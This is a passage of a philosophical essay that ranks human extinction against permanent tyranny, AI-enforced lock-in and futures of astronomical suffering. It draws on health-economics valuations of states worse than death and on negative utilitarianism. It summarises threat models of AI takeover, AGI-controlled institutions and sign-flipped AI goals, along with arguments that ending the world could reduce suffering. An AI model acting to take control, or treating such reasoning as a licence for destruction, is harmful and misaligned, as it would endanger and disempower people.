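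Bostrom argues that recovery also matters because people may be mistaken about what is good. He recommends preserving humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Survivors who keep that ability can improve their future, and could even choose to die out if they became convinced that this was best, whereas extinction could not be undone.

None of this makes T better than E, because T is permanent by definition, but it does give people a reason to doubt that any real regime would be T. Hutchinson (2026) takes roughly this view in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, pointing out that the death of a dictator has often brought down a dictatorship. She thinks longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, have good reason to focus on extinction, because most attempts to shape the distant future have effects that fade, while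 extinction clearly lasts.

AI may remove the way out of an entrenched regime. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a dominant world power could lock in a constitution using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over the courts, the police and the army. Every military robot would also be made to obey the constitution. Storing copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from destruction. If the systems in use changed as they learned, their overseers could reload the original and compare.

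Mortality might not limit the rulers either. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers, living indefinitely and filling every post in the army and police with copies of himself. Rulers might also design the next generation to support them, in which case they would not need to watch or threaten anyone. This makes permanent rule more plausible but misery less certain. A population designed for loyalty would not necessarily be content, but if it were, such a world could be closer to D than to T.

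Hutchinson doubts that lock-in is as likely to last as extinction. New technology has often upset the balance of power, and AGI should bring a great deal of it. MacAskill had argued in an essay the year before that the upheaval would end, and history would settle, once society had discovered nearly everything there was to discover. Nobody has evidence from a society like that. The failure of past tyrannies is weak evidence about rulers who do not age, but a regime would need an annual chance of collapse below one in a billion to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, which is a demanding standard even for an institution run by copies of the same machine.

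A regime can fall far short of that standard and still cause vast suffering. If T lasted a million years and then collapsed, it would contain 10¹⁴ lifetimes of misery, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. Yet it would take up only a thousandth of the time available. Whether the long recovery makes up for that misery depends on how much weight we give suffering, and on whether good lives can compensate for other people's torment.

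Extinction's permanence needs a similar check. Hutchinson grants that preventing extinction this decade makes little lasting difference if humanity dies out a few decades later. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, a civilisation that survives this century can expect only about ten more centuries, not the ten million in Bostrom's figure. People who count on the ten million must believe that the risk will fall to almost nothing. They often believe this because they expect humanity to settle space, but settlement might make values and institutions as permanent as it makes survival.

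Some longtermists have changed their priorities accordingly. MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, reported a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. Respondents ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power, and put biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not representative.

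### The people now alive

Extinction would kill about eight billion people without their consent. Even if it were painless, it would take away the years they would have had and everything they were working towards. Most people want to go on living even when conditions are bad. This is probably the most widely shared reason for putting extinction at the top, and it doesn't depend on any forecast of the far future.

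Some people think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On its strict version, people who never exist lose nothing, so the 10¹⁶ future lives don't count and only the deaths of existing people do. Extinction is then only slightly worse than the smaller of Parfit's wars, which kills 99 per cent of the same people. The gap between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as large as the gap between the two wars, so on this view the majority in the study were right about which gap is larger and Parfit was wrong. Lost potential and the interests of the living can both be used to defend extinction's place on the scale, but they put very different distances between it and the smaller war.

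For people now alive, D is clearly better than E. T is a closer call, although many people living in it would presumably choose it over immediate death. Their choice would be evidence, but not proof, that their lives are worth living. People also cling to life because they fear dying, have others who depend on them, or hope things will change. In T nothing will change, and the inhabitants may know it. It is hard to believe a mind in S would make the same choice.

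T also contains the generations born into it, who did not consent either. Many people think it is wrong to create a child who is certain to have a miserable life, but not wrong to decide against creating a happy one. On this view, the good lives that E prevents don't count, but the 10¹⁷ miserable lifetimes in T do, so T is far worse than E even though E kills everyone now alive. The interests of existing people make extinction worse than T only if future people don't count at all, even those who suffer.

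### Several outcomes share the name

So far extinction has meant E, an end with nobody afterwards. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise count an outcome as extinction only if the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and they set its value at zero. If extinction means only that all humans die, its value depends on what comes next.

| After the last human dies | Compared with an empty future |
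|---|---|
| Nobody ever follows (E) | The same |
| Another species or an alien civilisation eventually fills the gap | Better or worse, depending on how its members live |
| Machines without consciousness build a civilisation | The same, if only experience has value |
| Digital minds live well | Better |
| Digital minds live in torment (one version of S) | Worse |

The second row may be quite likely. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would have a more than 50 per cent chance of eventually building a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, our region stays empty in a quarter of cases. If a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than the simple calculation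 implies. These are one philosopher's guesses about events nobody has observed, but Forethought's essay shows that Parfit's total war need not end civilised history on Earth.

In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill says that in essentially all cases where AI disempowers humanity, AI goes on to settle space. He puts the chance that an event by 2100 permanently stops Earth-originating life from settling space at below 1 per cent. Preventing an AI takeover therefore mostly affects who shapes the future and how its inhabitants fare.

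MacAskill also thinks that humans would probably survive a takeover, and he puts the probability above 50 per cent and perhaps at 80 per cent or more. Sustaining all of present civilisation would use about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight wish to keep humans alive would be enough. One reader replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Another thought that a death rate under 5 per cent or over 95 per cent was more plausible than one in between. If MacAskill is right, most AI takeovers would rank lower on a scale of human deaths than a pandemic that killed everyone, even if the AI systems went on to fill the galaxy with suffering.

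## The case that needs no special weight on suffering

Anyone who thinks some lives are worse than no life at all has reason to doubt that extinction is the worst outcome, since a future made up entirely of such lives could also be worse than no future. This argument doesn't require counting a unit of suffering more heavily than a unit of happiness. Extra weight on suffering would make such a future worse still, but that future would already rank below extinction.

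### What each outcome loses

If, as before, the good future is worth 100 and an empty one 0, extinction loses 100 and a future worth −100 loses 200. Both outcomes lose the good future, and the second also adds misery, which accounts for the other 100. More generally, if the good future is worth G and the bad one −B, extinction loses G and the bad future loses G + B, which is larger whenever B is above zero.

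On these terms, the bad future is worse than extinction under any forecast. MacAskill's low estimate of how good survival would be lowers G, which reduces both losses by the same amount. The only dispute is how much worse the bad future is. It loses 1 + B/G times as much as extinction, so if G is 100, the ratio is 1.01 when B is 1 and 101 when B is 10,000.

A value of −100 describes a future with as many lives as the good one, each as far below zero as the good lives are above it. Ten times as many such lives would make the future worth −1,000. The size of B therefore depends on how many minds there are, which is a question about technology, and on how bad a life can be, which health economists have tried to measure.

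### Fates worse than extinction

Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks" in the full title of his 2017 talk, and gave two reasons for ranking them as worse than extinction. The first is that s-risks threaten sentient life throughout the universe, whereas extinction affects the future generations of humans or their successors. The second is that extinction removes everything valuable, while s-risks add things that people would want to avoid whatever else they cared about. He illustrated this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a digital copy of a woman called Greta refuses to run her owner's smart home. A man then speeds up time for the copy, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel asked his audience to imagine that suffering multiplied by many orders of magnitude.

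This comparison requires no special weight on suffering, although Daniel's organisation favours views that give it one. But s-risks rank worst partly because he defined them as having the largest possible scope and severity. An s-risk can also occur in a future that is good on balance, so his ranking is convincing for S but much less so for s-risks in general.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as an artificial general intelligence whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips stand for any worthless goal that an AI might pursue after humans are gone, so his threshold is close to E.

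Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on a theory of suffering either. He imagines an AI that tries to maximize V, a function that exactly describes everything humans value. If an error reversed the sign, the AI would minimize V and create the worst world by human standards, whatever those standards were. That world would be worse than one turned into paperclips as long as humans consider some things worse than death, which Yudkowsky takes for granted.

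He also thinks such outcomes are unlikely, because most simple goals would lead a powerful AI merely to kill people, whereas a hyperexistential catastrophe requires an AI that singles out outcomes of very low value. He still thinks it worth designing AI so that its failures stay far from these outcomes, because they would be so bad that even tiny probabilities matter. His example is the scenario in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a short story in which a computer keeps the last few humans alive to torture them. For anyone who thinks those survivors would be better off dead, that outcome is worse than E, as S is, but unlike S it has too few victims to count as an s-risk.

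The essay *varieties of doom* describes "doom" as covering a range of AI outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse, and argues that slipping between them creates an illusion of agreement. If someone estimates the probability of doom without saying which outcomes it includes, nobody can convert that estimate into an expected loss.

### How health economists measure states worse than death

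The idea that some lives are worse than no life also appears outside discussions of AI. Health economists measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health usually counts as less, and being dead counts as 0. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2026) uses QALYs to judge whether treatments offer the National Health Service value for money. It prefers to measure adults' quality of life with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three answers to each question and can describe 243 health states. The newer one has five and can describe 3,125.

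A "value set" gives each of these states a number based on interviews with the general public, using a method called the time trade-off. Stolk and colleagues describe the current version in *The Development and Strengthening of Methods for Valuing EQ-5D-5L*.

1. The interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the respondent would prefer ten years in it or ten years in full health.
2. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If *t* healthy years are as good as ten years in the state, the state has a value of *t*/10. A respondent who is indifferent at seven years has valued it at 0.7.
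3. Some respondents would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the state. No length of healthy life can express this, because nobody can live for fewer than zero years. The interviewer therefore puts ten years of full health in front of the ten bad years and compares this 20-year life with *t* years of full health.
4. If *x* is the value of the state, the 20-year life is worth 10 + 10*x* healthy years, so indifference means that 10 + 10*x* = *t*. A respondent who would accept six healthy years instead of the 20-year life has valued the state at −0.4.

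A negative value therefore means that the respondent would give up healthy years to avoid bad ones. In step 4, the respondent gives up four healthy years to avoid ten bad ones.

Rowen and colleagues (2026) used this method to produce the newest UK values in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, mostly by video, and each person valued ten states. The worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, had a value of −0.567. By the formula above, a respondent who gave it that value would be indifferent between about 4.3 healthy years and a life of ten healthy years followed by ten in the worst state. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it will adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry.

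The lowest value and the share of negative states differ between value sets.

| Value set | Lowest value | Share of states below 0 | Use by NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, three answers, fieldwork in 1993 | −0.594 | Over one third | Standard until now |
| England, five answers, 2018 | −0.285 | 5.1 per cent | Rejected |
| UK, five answers, 2026 | −0.567 | Roughly 13 per cent (estimate) | Replacing the 1993 values |

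The figures for England come from *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin and colleagues, 2018). NICE declined to use its value set because independent reviewers had concerns about the data and the modelling. The 13 per cent is an estimate that assumes the new values follow a bell curve, with the mean (0.322) and variance (0.084) reported in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026). The same method gives 33 per cent for the 1993 set, close to the true share. Values elsewhere fall in a similar range. The German set used in *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life*, a study of lymphoma patients, goes down to −0.661.

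The share of negative states also depends on how researchers turn the interviews into numbers. Biz and colleagues explain that the 1993 set deducts an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem in at least one area. This deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states and turns some of their values from positive to negative. The share is therefore weak evidence about how common lives worse than death are, but much better evidence that many people judge some conditions to be worse than being dead when an interviewer asks them directly. All three British sets have states below zero, despite differences in questionnaire, modelling and decade.

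### How far below zero a life can go

The researchers' design sets the lowest possible value in these interviews. Respondents can give up at most the ten healthy years at the start, so *t* is never below 0 and no state can get a value below −1. With 20 healthy years, the floor would be −2. Stolk and colleagues report that researchers had to balance this wider range against the length of the imaginary lifespan, among other things.

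Earlier interviews allowed far lower values. They asked respondents to compare immediate death with *t* years in full health followed by 10 − *t* years in the bad state. If a respondent judges the two equally good, the healthy years cancel the bad ones, and the state's value is −*t*/(10 − *t*). Needing five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives a value of −1, and needing nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three bad months gives −39. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) explain in *Drop Dead* that −39 was the minimum in the 1990s study because three months was the shortest time a respondent could choose.

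The researchers then rescaled the negative values so that the lowest was −1. Devlin and colleagues instead treated an answer of −1 as −1 or lower. Sampson and colleagues call both decisions strong, arbitrary and contradictory. For example, if researchers divided every negative value by 39, an answer of −1 would become about −0.03, whereas a cut-off at −1 would leave it unchanged and raise an answer of −39 to −1.

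How much worse than extinction a future can be depends on how this dispute is resolved. Suppose the good future consists of lives in full health and is worth 100, and the bad future has the same number of lives, of the same length.

| Value of every life in the bad future | Value of the future | Loss | Loss relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.567, the worst state in the new UK set | −56.7 | 156.7 | About 1.6 times |
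| −1, the floor in current interviews | −100 | 200 | 2 times |
| −39, the floor in the older interviews | −3,900 | 4,000 | 40 times |

In all three rows, the bad future is worse than extinction. The size of its loss differs by a factor of about 25 across the rows, and much of that difference comes from a decision about interview design. Assuming that the worst life is exactly as bad as the best life is good amounts to choosing the middle row.

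The interviews probably cannot settle the matter. Sampson and colleagues cite evidence that differences between values below zero are not meaningful, though they think there is good reason to believe the states themselves differ. Having extreme problems in every area is presumably worse than having them in every area except anxiety and depression. The questionnaire also describes illness and disability, and no interviewer asked about an existence deliberately made as painful as possible, so the lowest possible value may be below −39.

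Distances like these affect real decisions. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 NICE decisions with the new values, which are higher for most states and closer together but still score full health at 1 and being dead at 0. The estimated benefit of non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it fell by 37.5 per cent on average, while that of cancer drugs rose by 12.5 per cent. The change in spacing made some treatments look like much better value than others.

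### Whose judgement counts

Most people who value these states have never been in them. A healthy person who imagines being unable to walk may think mainly of the shock of losing the ability, while someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years has had time to adapt. For this reason, Swedish officials have preferred patients' values to those of the general public. In *People in states worse than dead*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) asked whether people whose answers put them below zero on the UK scale would rather be dead. Sampson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that negative values make it harder to measure health as patients experience it.

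Respondents may also misunderstand the task. In one study that Sampson and colleagues describe, more than 40 per cent did not realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life for them. People who rate a state as worse than dead may mean that it is worse than dying, or only that it is very bad. Attitudes to euthanasia explain some of the differences between people's answers, which suggests that the answers reflect more than views about health. More than half of the valuation studies in one review excluded some answers because of how they rated health states relative to being dead.

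These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, and perhaps to think that the value sets rate too many conditions as worse than death. They weaken the argument about extinction much less, because it requires only that some possible life is worse than none. To reject that, someone would have to hold that a patient in any condition, however painful and hopeless, would be right to prefer living to dying. Sampson and colleagues note that some people hold this view, for religious or other reasons. People who hold it can keep extinction at the bottom of the scale, whatever patients say in interviews.

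Human adaptation is also a poor guide to these futures. A person who loses a leg can find other sources of pleasure, but nobody could expect that of the minds in S, which are by definition in torment. Designers might also prevent a mind from adapting at all.

### From one life to a whole future

A respondent who prefers death to ten years in pain is judging a single life, with no benefits to other people to weigh against the pain. A whole future can contain such lives and still be better than an empty one, as in the earlier example of one tortured prisoner in a happy galaxy. The inference from one life to a whole future holds when every life in that future is worse than non-existence, or when the good lives are too few to make up for the bad ones. Accordingly, Liu and Writer's script for an animated video about s-risks describes a fate worse than extinction as one that makes the lives of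 those it affects worse than non-existence.

They also consider someone who thinks that even a life with a great deal of suffering is preferable to non-existence. They call this objection reasonable but answer that extinction need not be the alternative. If one galaxy is full of suffering and many others are full of happy people, almost everyone would agree that freeing the suffering galaxy would be good. This is a convincing reason to care about s-risks, but it doesn't support ranking any outcome as worse than extinction, since someone could accept all of it and still think extinction the worst outcome.

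Another objection is that a future may have value apart from how its inhabitants feel. Someone might value the survival of knowledge and art for its own sake, or the custodianship that Bostrom describes. We can add this value to the arithmetic. If a civilisation's survival is worth C in itself, a miserable future is worth C − B, which is worse than extinction once B exceeds C. The only ways to avoid this result are to give survival unlimited value or to hold that C grows as fast as the misery does. Neither is attractive in the case of S, where doubling the number of tormented minds adds nothing obvious to art or knowledge.

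The ranking may also seem to recommend extinction. A reader of Liu and Writer's script asked whether human extinction could then be desirable as a way to avoid an s-risk. Another reader replied that a world without humans might well be better than a world of astronomical suffering, just as ceasing to exist is better than going to hell, but that this is no reason to promote extinction. Many actions that make extinction more likely seem to make s-risks more likely too, and any effort spent causing extinction would do far more good if spent preventing s-risks. Health economists face a similar worry. They have assigned negative values to health states for decades, and Sampson and colleagues say that decisions about letting a patient die should rest on ethical considerations, such as a person's rights and a doctor's duties, rather than economic ones.

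### Whether an empty future is the right zero

The history of the QALY scale shows how the choice of what to measure can decide whether anything ranks below death. According to Sampson and colleagues, an influential index from 1970 measured how well people could carry out daily activities. It defined death as a complete absence of function, which ruled out ranking agony below death before anybody had compared the two. Two years later, another team set being dead at 0 "for convenience" and allowed for fates worse than death. Scales that measure lost potential have the same limitation as the 1970 index. They can't rank any future below extinction, because no future can lose more than all of its potential.

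Sampson and colleagues go further and argue that health economists should stop using death as the zero. Being dead is not a state of health, they say, because nobody experiences it. They point out that someone who filled in the questionnaire on behalf of a dead person might report a complete inability to do anything but no pain or anxiety, and that this combination often scores above zero. Other possible anchors include unconsciousness, sleep and the worst state the questionnaire can describe. Similarly, an empty future contains nobody whose life could go well or badly, so it is unclear how it can share a scale with futures that contain people.

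Part of this objection is harmless. Losses depend only on the distances between outcomes, and moving the zero does not change those distances. If S gets 0, extinction 50 and the good future 100, the loss from S is 100 and the loss from extinction is 50, so the loss from S is still twice the loss from extinction.

Where zero falls on the scale for a single life does matter, however, because futures contain different numbers of lives. Suppose economists gave the worst UK health state a value of 0 and kept full health at 1. A state that the public considers exactly as bad as being dead would then have a value of about 0.36. Ten years in it would count as 3.6 healthy years, and adding a billion people in the worst state would count as no harm. Sampson and colleagues are right that economists can compare two treatments for pain without deciding which states are worse than death, but nobody can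 compare a crowded future with an empty one without deciding that.

Other health economists hold that all health states have the same value if they last for no time. Roudijk and colleagues, with whom Sampson and colleagues disagree, conclude from this that being dead should be the zero. The same reasoning works for futures. If T and S lasted for no time, both would be identical to E. As their inhabitants live their lives, the value of each future rises or falls from that shared starting point, and a future whose value falls below it is worse than E. Sampson and colleagues accept that the dead accumulate no QALYs, but they reject asking people to value being dead as if it were an illness.

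The health evidence is an imperfect guide to the value of an empty future because death takes away a person's plans and relationships, while someone who never exists loses nothing. A patient who prefers death to a condition must think the condition is bad enough to outweigh those losses. A life might therefore be bad enough that it would have been better not to create it, but not so bad that the person living it would choose to die. If so, more lives fall below the zero point for futures than the interviews suggest. The deaths of people now alive still count against E, but T and S could contain vastly more people.

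### T and S compared with extinction

T's ranking against E is contestable because the average value of its lives may be close to zero. T contains 10¹⁷ lifetimes, so a small change in that average has an enormous effect on the total. An average of 0.05 would make T equivalent to 5 × 10¹⁵ lifetimes in full health and much better than E, while an average of −0.05 would make it worse than E by the same amount. Nobody can measure the quality of life under an imaginary regime precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

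The health evidence is mixed. Most EQ-5D states have positive values, and many people in T might be physically healthy. But Rowen and colleagues found that anxiety or depression and the loss of usual activities, which a tyranny would probably cause, affect the new UK values relatively more than they affected the 1993 values. The interviews also ask about ten years, while people in T would be miserable from birth to death and would know that their children would be too. Calling T "miserable" could mean that its average value is 0.2 or −0.2.

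The gap between T and E is still small on a scale that includes the good future. If a future with the same number of lives in full health is worth 100, T is worth 5 in the first case and −5 in the second. Compared with that future, T loses 95 or 105 and E loses 100. Two people who disagree about whether T is worse than E can therefore agree that preventing T and preventing E are worth nearly the same. T loses much more than E only if its inhabitants' lives are far below zero.

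The disagreement about S is only over how far below E it ranks. Anyone who accepts that some lives are worse than none and counts the minds in S must rank it below E, because those minds are in torment and S has no comparable happiness to offset this. A person can still reject one of those conditions, for example by holding that minds which do not yet exist have no claim on us. Doubting that computers can suffer lowers the probability of S but does not change its rank, because a future of computers without experiences is not S. The ranking also does not depend on pessimism about the future. DiGiovanni notes that preventing the worst cases may still be a top priority for someone who is optimistic about the long-term future overall.

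## The case from giving suffering more weight than happiness

S ranks below E even if a unit of suffering counts for no more than a unit of happiness. Some philosophers think it counts for more. Giving suffering a weight above 1 lowers S further, but it also lowers the value of every other future that contains suffering, including good ones. At a high enough weight, an ordinary good future falls below the zero point and extinction is no longer a loss.

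### Raising the weight

Suppose the good future contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, so that with equal weights it is worth 100, as before. S contains 100 units of suffering and no happiness. With a suffering weight of *w*, the good future is worth 110 − 10*w* and S is worth −100*w*. The loss from extinction is therefore 110 − 10*w*, and the loss from S is 100*w* greater, or 110 + 90*w*.

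| Suffering weight | Value of the good future | Value of S | Loss from extinction | Loss from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −100 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 70 | −400 | 70 | 470 |
| 10 | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 11 | 0 | −1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 20 | −90 | −2,000 | −90 (a gain) | 1,910 |

MacAskill's tentative range for the weight runs from 4 to 10. At 4, the loss from S is about seven times the loss from extinction, and at 10 it is 101 times. The loss from S roughly doubles over this range, but the ratio rises mostly because the loss from extinction falls to a seventh, since the future it prevents is worth much less when suffering counts for more.

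The good future's value falls to zero when suffering gets 11 times the weight of happiness, because that future has 11 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. A future with 101 units of happiness and 1 of suffering would stay above zero until the weight reached 101. Someone can therefore give suffering far more weight than most people do and still regard extinction as a terrible loss, provided they expect later generations to get rid of nearly all suffering.

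Past the break-even point, the order of the better outcomes also changes. Suppose D has the same mix as the good future at a hundredth of the scale, with 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering. At a weight of 20, D is worth −0.9 and the good future −90, so permanent powerlessness ranks above a flourishing civilisation only because it contains fewer people. T falls below E at a much lower weight. If its average life is worth 0.05, from 0.50 units of happiness minus 0.45 of suffering, this happens as soon as the weight passes 1.11.

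### Suffering that no happiness can balance

Some people think no weight on suffering is high enough, however much happiness is set against it. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to weighing pain against pleasure at all, and especially to weighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". In 1958 R. N. Smart took from Popper the principle that people should minimise suffering, named it negative utilitarianism, and attacked it. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that he had meant the principle only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy.

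Ord, a philosopher who rejects the whole family, sorts its members by strength. Views with a suffering weight above 1 are the weak kind. Three stronger kinds have no finite weight:

- On a threshold view, there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh, but happiness can make up for milder suffering.
- On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering at all, although happiness still decides between futures with equal suffering.
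- On the absolute or strict view, only suffering counts.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) places Jamie Mayerfeld's 1999 book among the weak views, Magnus Vinding's 2020 book among the threshold views, and Lukas Gloor's essay *Tranquilism* (2017) close to the strict view. The center researches and argues for suffering-focused ethics, an umbrella term for views that make reducing suffering the priority.

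The usual reason for a threshold is horror at torture, but *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) derives one from two claims that many people find plausible. One is that a large enough population of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that enough lives that fall even slightly short of being worth living can always outweigh any number of good lives. Mogensen does not say the result is true, but asks what we would have to accept in order to reject it.

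1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2*k* slightly bad ones, and *m* tortured lives no worse than *m* × *k*. But some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, so the supposition is false. A single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
2. Take any group of good lives. Some number *n* of slightly bad lives outweighs it, so adding both groups to the world makes the world worse.
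3. One tortured life is worse than those *n* slightly bad lives. Adding the good lives together with one tortured life therefore also makes the world worse, however many good lives there are and however good they are.

The argument assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the comparison. Mogensen thinks the first assumption is the easiest to give up, but giving it up only weakens the conclusion, which then applies to some number of tortured lives instead of one. The two remaining ways to avoid the conclusion are to accept that a vast number of slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of slightly bad ones.

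Both escapes affect the scale. If enough slightly bad lives are worse than billions of tortured ones, a T with enough people could rank below a small S. If some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones, a future with a few such lives could be better than E even if it also contained a T of any size.

Mayerfeld supported a threshold more directly, with a thought experiment by William James. Mogensen discusses a later version, Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a blissful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers object to using the child as a means, which is a judgement about how to treat people, not about how good the city is. When he imagines the child in a far-off country, with Omelas's happiness at stake only because rescuing the child would destroy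 it, he no longer feels that the child's suffering outweighs everything. Mayerfeld reports that this kind of change does not alter his own intuition. I don't see how thinking more about the story could settle this disagreement, and the derivation from the two general claims is better support for a threshold.

On a threshold view, E ranks above any future that contains even one life below the threshold. A large future almost certainly contains one, unless the threshold is extremely low. Mogensen allows that the threshold could be so low that nobody can be confident anyone will ever live that badly. In that case, the good future would still rank above E, and S would still rank below E.

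Strict negative utilitarianism changes the scale most. On the numbers above, the good future is worth −10 and S is worth −100, while E is worth 0, the highest value a future can have. The amount of happiness in a future makes no difference to its value. S contained 10⁴⁵ years of torment on a billionth of the computing capacity in Bostrom's estimate. If the rest of that capacity ran happy lives, all but a billionth of the civilisation's experience would be happy, but the strict view would still rank that future level with S. T, with 10¹⁹ person-years of misery, would rank far above both.

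Simon Knutsson accepts a view of this kind and would say the example misdescribes the happy lives. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) claims that there is no positive well-being. When Knutsson calls an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he means that it contains less discomfort than usual. He has never noticed himself having an experience that was better than neutral, even at moments of great success, when he mainly felt relief. If he is right, the 110 units of happiness are worth nothing, and only the suffering in the good future counts. Most people believe they have had experiences that were better than neutral, and Knutsson concedes that he and they may only disagree about how to label those experiences.

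### Creating happy lives and creating miserable ones

Another family of views holds that making existing people happier is good but creating new happy people is neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Few people are neutral about creating people who would be miserable. The procreation asymmetry combines these two positions, holding that there is no duty to create a happy life but that it is wrong to create a miserable one.

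*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) sets out one way to derive the asymmetry between creating good lives and creating bad ones. The derivation starts from the person-affecting idea that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. It adds that nobody can be better off for coming into existence with a good life, because the alternative is no life rather than a worse one, but that a person can be worse off for coming into existence with a bad life. Jacob Nebel has argued that these last two claims, although they look like an arbitrary pair, are much easier to defend together than they first appear. Other philosophers, including Johann Frick and Teruji Thomas, have defended the asymmetry in different ways.

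The asymmetry applies to lives, so it matters how suffering is distributed among people. If everyone in the good future has 11 hours of happiness for each hour of suffering, every life is a good one. Creating those lives is neutral, so the future ranks equal to E, setting aside the deaths of people now alive. If instead one life in twelve is nothing but suffering and the others are nothing but happiness, the totals are the same, but the future ranks below E because the happy lives do not offset the miserable ones. A suffering weight or a strict view would treat these two futures the same.

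David Benatar, who has defended an asymmetry between good and bad since 1997, thinks even ordinary lives are bad. Knutsson quotes his judgement that the quality of human life is "actually quite awful" and that people overrate their own lives because of bias. If he is right, nearly every large future is worse than an empty one. The asymmetry does not require this pessimism, and DiGiovanni points out that it also doesn't require giving suffering priority over the happiness of people who already exist.

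| View | S compared with E | Good future with 11 parts happiness to 1 part suffering, compared with E |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Worse | Better |
| Suffering weight above 1 | Worse by a wider margin | Better until the weight reaches 11 |
| Threshold | Worse | Worse if it contains one life below the threshold |
| Procreation asymmetry | Worse | Level or worse, apart from the deaths of people now alive |
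| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worse | Worse |

The views agree about S. They disagree about the good future, and therefore about whether extinction is a loss at all.

### The objection that these views favour destroying the world

R. N. Smart's 1958 argument is still the best-known objection. If the only aim is to minimise suffering, then someone who could destroy the world ought to do it, because this would cause far less suffering than everyday life otherwise would. Ord repeats the argument and adds that it would hold even if the means were violent. Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher who thought that some evils are too bad for any good to outweigh, had already raised the problem against his own theory in 1955.

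Knutsson replies that other forms of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, have a parallel problem. Traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, implies that it would be right to kill everybody painlessly, even in a paradise with no suffering, and replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly higher. Traditional utilitarians can answer that such a chance will never arise in practice, or that decent people should cultivate dispositions that rule out mass killing. Negative utilitarians can give the same answers, and Knutsson finds them no less convincing. He thinks the traditional theory is in a weaker position, since killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony, is generally easier to justify than killing to make room for happier beings. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that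 Johan Gustafsson, in *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, also grants that many common objections have counterparts for the traditional theory.

Knutsson's reply is a good one to anyone who uses Smart's argument to choose between utilitarian theories, but it helps much less with ranking outcomes. Knutsson deliberately concentrates on the act of killing and sets aside whether the negative utilitarian's theory of value is plausible, but a severity scale needs only the theory of value. If everyone in a paradise died painlessly in their sleep, and the only suffering this prevented was one person's headache, a traditional utilitarian would call it an enormous loss and a strict negative utilitarian would call it an improvement. People who find the second judgment incredible are not reacting to violence, and the parallel with replacement gives them no reason to change their minds.

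Knutsson also argues that ending life on Earth would be no great loss, because most sentient beings fare badly. He cites welfare scores by two specialists in farm animals, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and beef cattle 6 and 2. For chickens raised for meat, they were 11 points apart, with one giving 3 and the other −8. Knutsson says these scores are judgement calls. They also matter if suffering and happiness get equal weight. If there is less happiness in the world than most people assume, a lower weight on suffering is enough to cancel it.

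Some philosophers have changed the theory to avoid Smart's conclusion. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, proposes minimising the frustration of needs instead of suffering. Mogensen argues that a threshold view ranks populations as better or worse but implies no duty to bring about the better one unless we add consequentialism.

### Ord's other objections

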